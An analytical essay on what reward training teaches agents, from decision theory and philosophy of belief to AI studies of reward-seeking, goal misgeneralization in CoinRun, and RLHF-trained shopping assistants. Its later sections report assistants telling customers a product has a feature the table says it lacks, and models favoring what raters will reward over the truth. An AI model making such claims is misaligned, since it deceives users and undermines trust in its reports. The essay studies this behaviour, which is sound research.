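These accounts disagree about a walker that REINFORCE has trained to always stay at home. If beliefs are stored representations, the walker may have none, since nothing in a bare habit would be false if the path were safe. On Ramsey's account, the habit is a belief that the path is dangerous. Dennett's answer would depend on what else the walker does, such as whether it also avoids a second entrance to the same path. Someone who studied the policy could learn from it only that staying at home had earned more reward than walking.

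The most useful standard for judging what feedback teaches lies somewhere between Anscombe's and Dennett's. A state that tracks the world should guide different actions when the agent's aims change. Habits that reward has built for one aim often fail this test because they combine how likely something is with how much it matters.

### Two animals that flee

Suppose an animal hears a rustle and can flee or stay. Staying costs L if there is a predator, and fleeing costs k if there isn't. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If the probability of a predator is p, staying costs pL on average and fleeing costs (1 − p)k, so the animal does better to flee when

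p / (1 − p) × L / k > 1

In one forest, predators cause 5 per cent of rustles, and ignoring a predator does 100 times as much harm as fleeing needlessly. The left-hand side is 0.05/0.95 × 100, or 5.26. In another forest, predators cause half of rustles, but ignoring one does only 5.26 times as much harm as fleeing needlessly, which again gives 5.26. Reward trains the animals in both forests to flee.

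Value estimates don't distinguish the two cases either. Let the losses be L = 100 and k = 1 in the first forest, and L = 10 and k = 1.9 in the second. In both, staying brings an average reward of −5 and fleeing brings −0.95, so two value learners end up with identical estimates. The average policy-gradient update is also the same if the chance of fleeing is the same. But the individual rewards differ, since an animal that stays loses 100 on one rustle in 20 in the first forest and 10 on half the rustles in the second. A Bayesian with suitable hypotheses could use that difference, but a learner that keeps only an average discards it.

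It would therefore be a mistake to read the flight as a belief that a predator is probably there, since 19 in 20 flights in the first forest are unnecessary. The simple form of Ramsey's account leads to this mistake, because each flight succeeds only if there is a predator.

### Why choices alone don't settle it

The same problem arises when economists and statisticians try to infer people's probabilities from their choices. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the utility of the outcome in that state. If we make a state ten times as probable and every utility in it a tenth as large, all the products stay the same, and so do the choices. (The new probabilities may need rescaling to add up to 1, which doesn't affect choices either.)

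Savage's theorem avoids this by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that this assumption doesn't determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first case and getting a dollar in the second. If a dollar is equally valuable in both cases, the trader thinks they are equally likely. But the trader is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second, so the same preferences imply a probability of 0.6 for the first case if a yen is equally valuable in both.

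Ramsey had seen part of the difficulty. His method for measuring degrees of belief begins with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, so "There is a predator behind that bush" is a poor candidate.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), show that preferences become much harder to infer without that assumption. They divide a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Many such pairs produce the same policy. The fleeing animal may be a perfect planner that wants to be safe, or one that wants only to run when it hears a rustle. It may want nothing and run by reflex, or it may want to be eaten and always choose the action that serves that goal least.

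Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't rule out the silly explanations, because they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The reflex, for example, requires little more than a description of the policy. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe both what the person wants and the particular ways in which they plan badly. More observations of behaviour don't help, since each silly explanation fits whatever the agent does. The result is about preferences, but it applies to beliefs too, because false beliefs are one way a planner can go wrong. To infer an agent's beliefs, we therefore have to assume something about which parts of the agent are its beliefs and how well it uses them.

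### Changing the stakes

With a modest assumption of that kind, we can run a practical test. We change the stakes or the goal, make sure the agent knows about the change, and see whether its behaviour adjusts before any new training.

The change in stakes has to make animals with different beliefs act differently. Making predators a tenth as harmful in both forests lowers both ratios from 5.26 to 0.53, so two animals with accurate beliefs would both stop fleeing, and we couldn't tell their beliefs apart. If L/k is instead set to 10 in both forests, an animal that gives predators a probability of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.53 and should stay, while one that gives them 0.5 has a ratio of 10 and should flee. An animal with only the trained habit keeps fleeing whatever the stakes are.

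A new goal can also distinguish the two animals. If we start rewarding accurate forecasts under a proper scoring rule, one should report 0.05 and the other 0.5. The rats that ran a maze well as soon as they found food there passed a test of this kind.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an agent may estimate the danger well but not understand that the stakes have changed, or have no way to pass the estimate to the part that selects actions. Success is also ambiguous if the agent trained with many different stakes, since it may have learned a separate response to each. But a policy that responds correctly to every combination of danger and stakes has to keep track of both, and the distinction between a belief and a large set of habits then starts to matter less.

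### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is best seen as whatever updates an agent's cognition, not as what the agent pursues. On this view, a trained agent may not care about what the experimenter cares about.

In Turner's main example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it still has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up maximizing reward, but they assume that it tries everything, which real learners don't do. A robot that did would soon destroy itself, and people avoid becoming addicted to cocaine by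 never taking it.

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates part of this argument. A model acts, and a separate procedure then scores the actions and changes the model's parameters. The model never observes the score. The essay compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do, which produces a dog that sits on command even though no dog has ever received a biscuit.

That description fits plain policy gradients, but commenters pointed out that it doesn't fit a Decision Transformer or an actor that shares a network with its critic.

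The most serious objection to Turner came from a commenter who accepted the account of how training works but doubted the conclusion. If an agent understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more reward than "complete the task", so training should favour it over time. The advantage needn't be large, and when people supply the rewards, an agent can almost always gain a slight one by working out what they will rate highly. Others replied that an agent might avoid situations in which completing the task doesn't earn the most reward, or that training might favour a simpler policy even if it earned slightly less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to take reward-seeking seriously: a single goal that applies everywhere may get reinforced in more situations than a goal tied to one task.

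In a note added in 2023, Turner restricted the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Turner also withdrew an argument that reward-seeking was unlikely because an agent would have to think about reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so that learning can strengthen thoughts about reward they can already produce. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from finding unintended ways to pass a test, which language models often do. The remaining claim about what reward does to an agent is hard to dispute, but the forecast about what agents will end up pursuing is much less certain.

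### Beliefs have a standard that goals lack

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* uses an experiment by Langosco and colleagues as its main illustration. They trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game called CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

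On Whyte's account, what this agent believes depends on what it wants. If it wants the coin, it acts as if it believes the coin is on the right. If it wants to reach the right-hand end, it needn't have any belief about the coin. Its history of rewards is compatible with both desires.

But if the agent believes that the coin is on the right, it is wrong, and anyone can check this by looking at the screen, whereas an agent that wants to be on the right isn't wrong about anything. Varied training also tends to correct a false belief that the agent uses in many tasks, much as varied tasks led simulated organisms to see quantities in their true order. It can rule out some goals too, but it pushes the remaining ones towards whatever the rewards have in common, which may not be what the designer intended. If Turner is right, we should generally worry more about what such agents want than about what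 they believe.

That reassurance fails when the people giving the rewards are mistaken. A false answer can then earn the most reward on every task, as when users wrongly believe a path is safe and reward the agent for saying so. Training will make the agent give that answer, but it may not make the agent believe it. Researchers have begun to study whether language models come to believe the false answers they are rewarded for.

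### What a shopping assistant says and what it believes

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects how much people like an answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech indifferent to truth.

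The models played an assistant in an online shop. A customer wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen, and the assistant had a table of product details that the customer couldn't see. The researchers made three versions of the table for each of 1,200 scenarios. In the first, the cheapest product had the feature. In the second, it lacked the feature, and in the third, the table didn't show whether it had it. Another language model then judged what the assistant had told the customer.

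| How often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8b, table silent | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8b, feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7b, table silent | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama-2-7b, feature absent | 18.8% | 70.9% |

To measure belief, the researchers asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. The index is near 0 when the claims follow the beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

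Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less committed to reporting the truth, more than it confused them about what was true. Their best evidence is that claims became more frequent especially where the model's stated belief in them was low. The assistant would tell a customer that a product had the feature, then give a low probability that it did when asked directly.

The index alone can't show that RLHF left the model's beliefs intact, because it would also have risen if RLHF had scrambled the beliefs and left the claims alone. Comparing the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers before and after training would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give that accuracy as a number. The beliefs were also undemanding. When the feature was absent, the model could read this from the table it was given, so the experiment mostly shows that the model could still read the table.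 It provides little evidence about whether years of flattering answers about medicine or politics would change what a model takes to be true about those subjects.

The model's answer to the yes-or-no question is also an output of training. Training on chats with customers may not have changed how the model answers quizzes, in which case it behaves differently in the two settings and we are choosing to call one of those behaviours its belief. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related doubt about a different experiment, in which a model had to keep a secret word in a guessing game. Asking the model afterwards shows what it favours at that moment, but it may not have settled on anything before being asked.

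Still, the quiz changed the assistant's goal, if crudely, from pleasing a customer to answering correctly, and its behaviour apparently adjusted without new training. This is some evidence that the assistant tracked the facts separately from what was useful to say.

### Evidence from 2026

The procedure doesn't guarantee this separation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that RLHF changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so it doesn't add a separate layer that could be removed to leave the original model intact. But changing those parameters doesn't necessarily change all of that knowledge, and finding out what changed requires measurement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on preferences can increase agreement with users, but it measures only whether an answer matches the user's stance, so it can't distinguish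 a model that merely voices agreement from one that has adopted the user's view.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, instead trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They scaled the results so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then had models play historical figures and tested falsehoods that those people would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an aether carries light.

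The study compared three kinds of training. In the simplest, the model learned from 300 in-character answers. In "character training", it first learned to prefer another model's in-character answers to its own out-of-character ones, then learned from in-character descriptions of itself. The third produced "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. The probes for this third kind used different falsehoods, mainly denials of historical atrocities or praise for those responsible, so the last row of the table is only roughly comparable with the others.

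| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Shift of the falsehoods towards "true" | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With examples alone, the model learned to talk like Darwin, but the probe's readings hardly changed. After character training, the model defended its false claims about as stubbornly as the misaligned model did, but the probe's readings shifted less than half as far. Someone who follows Dennett would credit the two models with beliefs of similar strength, while someone who looks for a stored representation would not. However, Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track only something related to truth, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

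Character training is also the closest of the three to RLHF, because its first stage trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the preferences came from a description of a character, not from people's approval, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two stages changed the probe's readings.

Training on how someone reacts may be enough to instil a belief. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned to respond as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When tested as standard assistants or with no role at all, they retained the trained belief at 44 to 88 per cent of its original strength. It also affected their choices in other tasks. Putting the belief in the prompt, with no training, reproduced those effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, which suggests that the effects came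 from the belief itself. A state that carries over to new roles and tasks meets much of the test for a belief, which a mere habit would fail. However, these models learned by imitating examples, not from reward.

Neither experiment trained a model on human approval, so neither shows whether the shopping assistant would eventually come to believe its own sales talk. One could test this by training it on approval and then giving it a new task, such as listing every product that lacks the feature for a customer who would return any product without it. The assistant would still produce the right list if it had only learned what to say, but would leave off the cheapest product if it had come to believe its sales talk.
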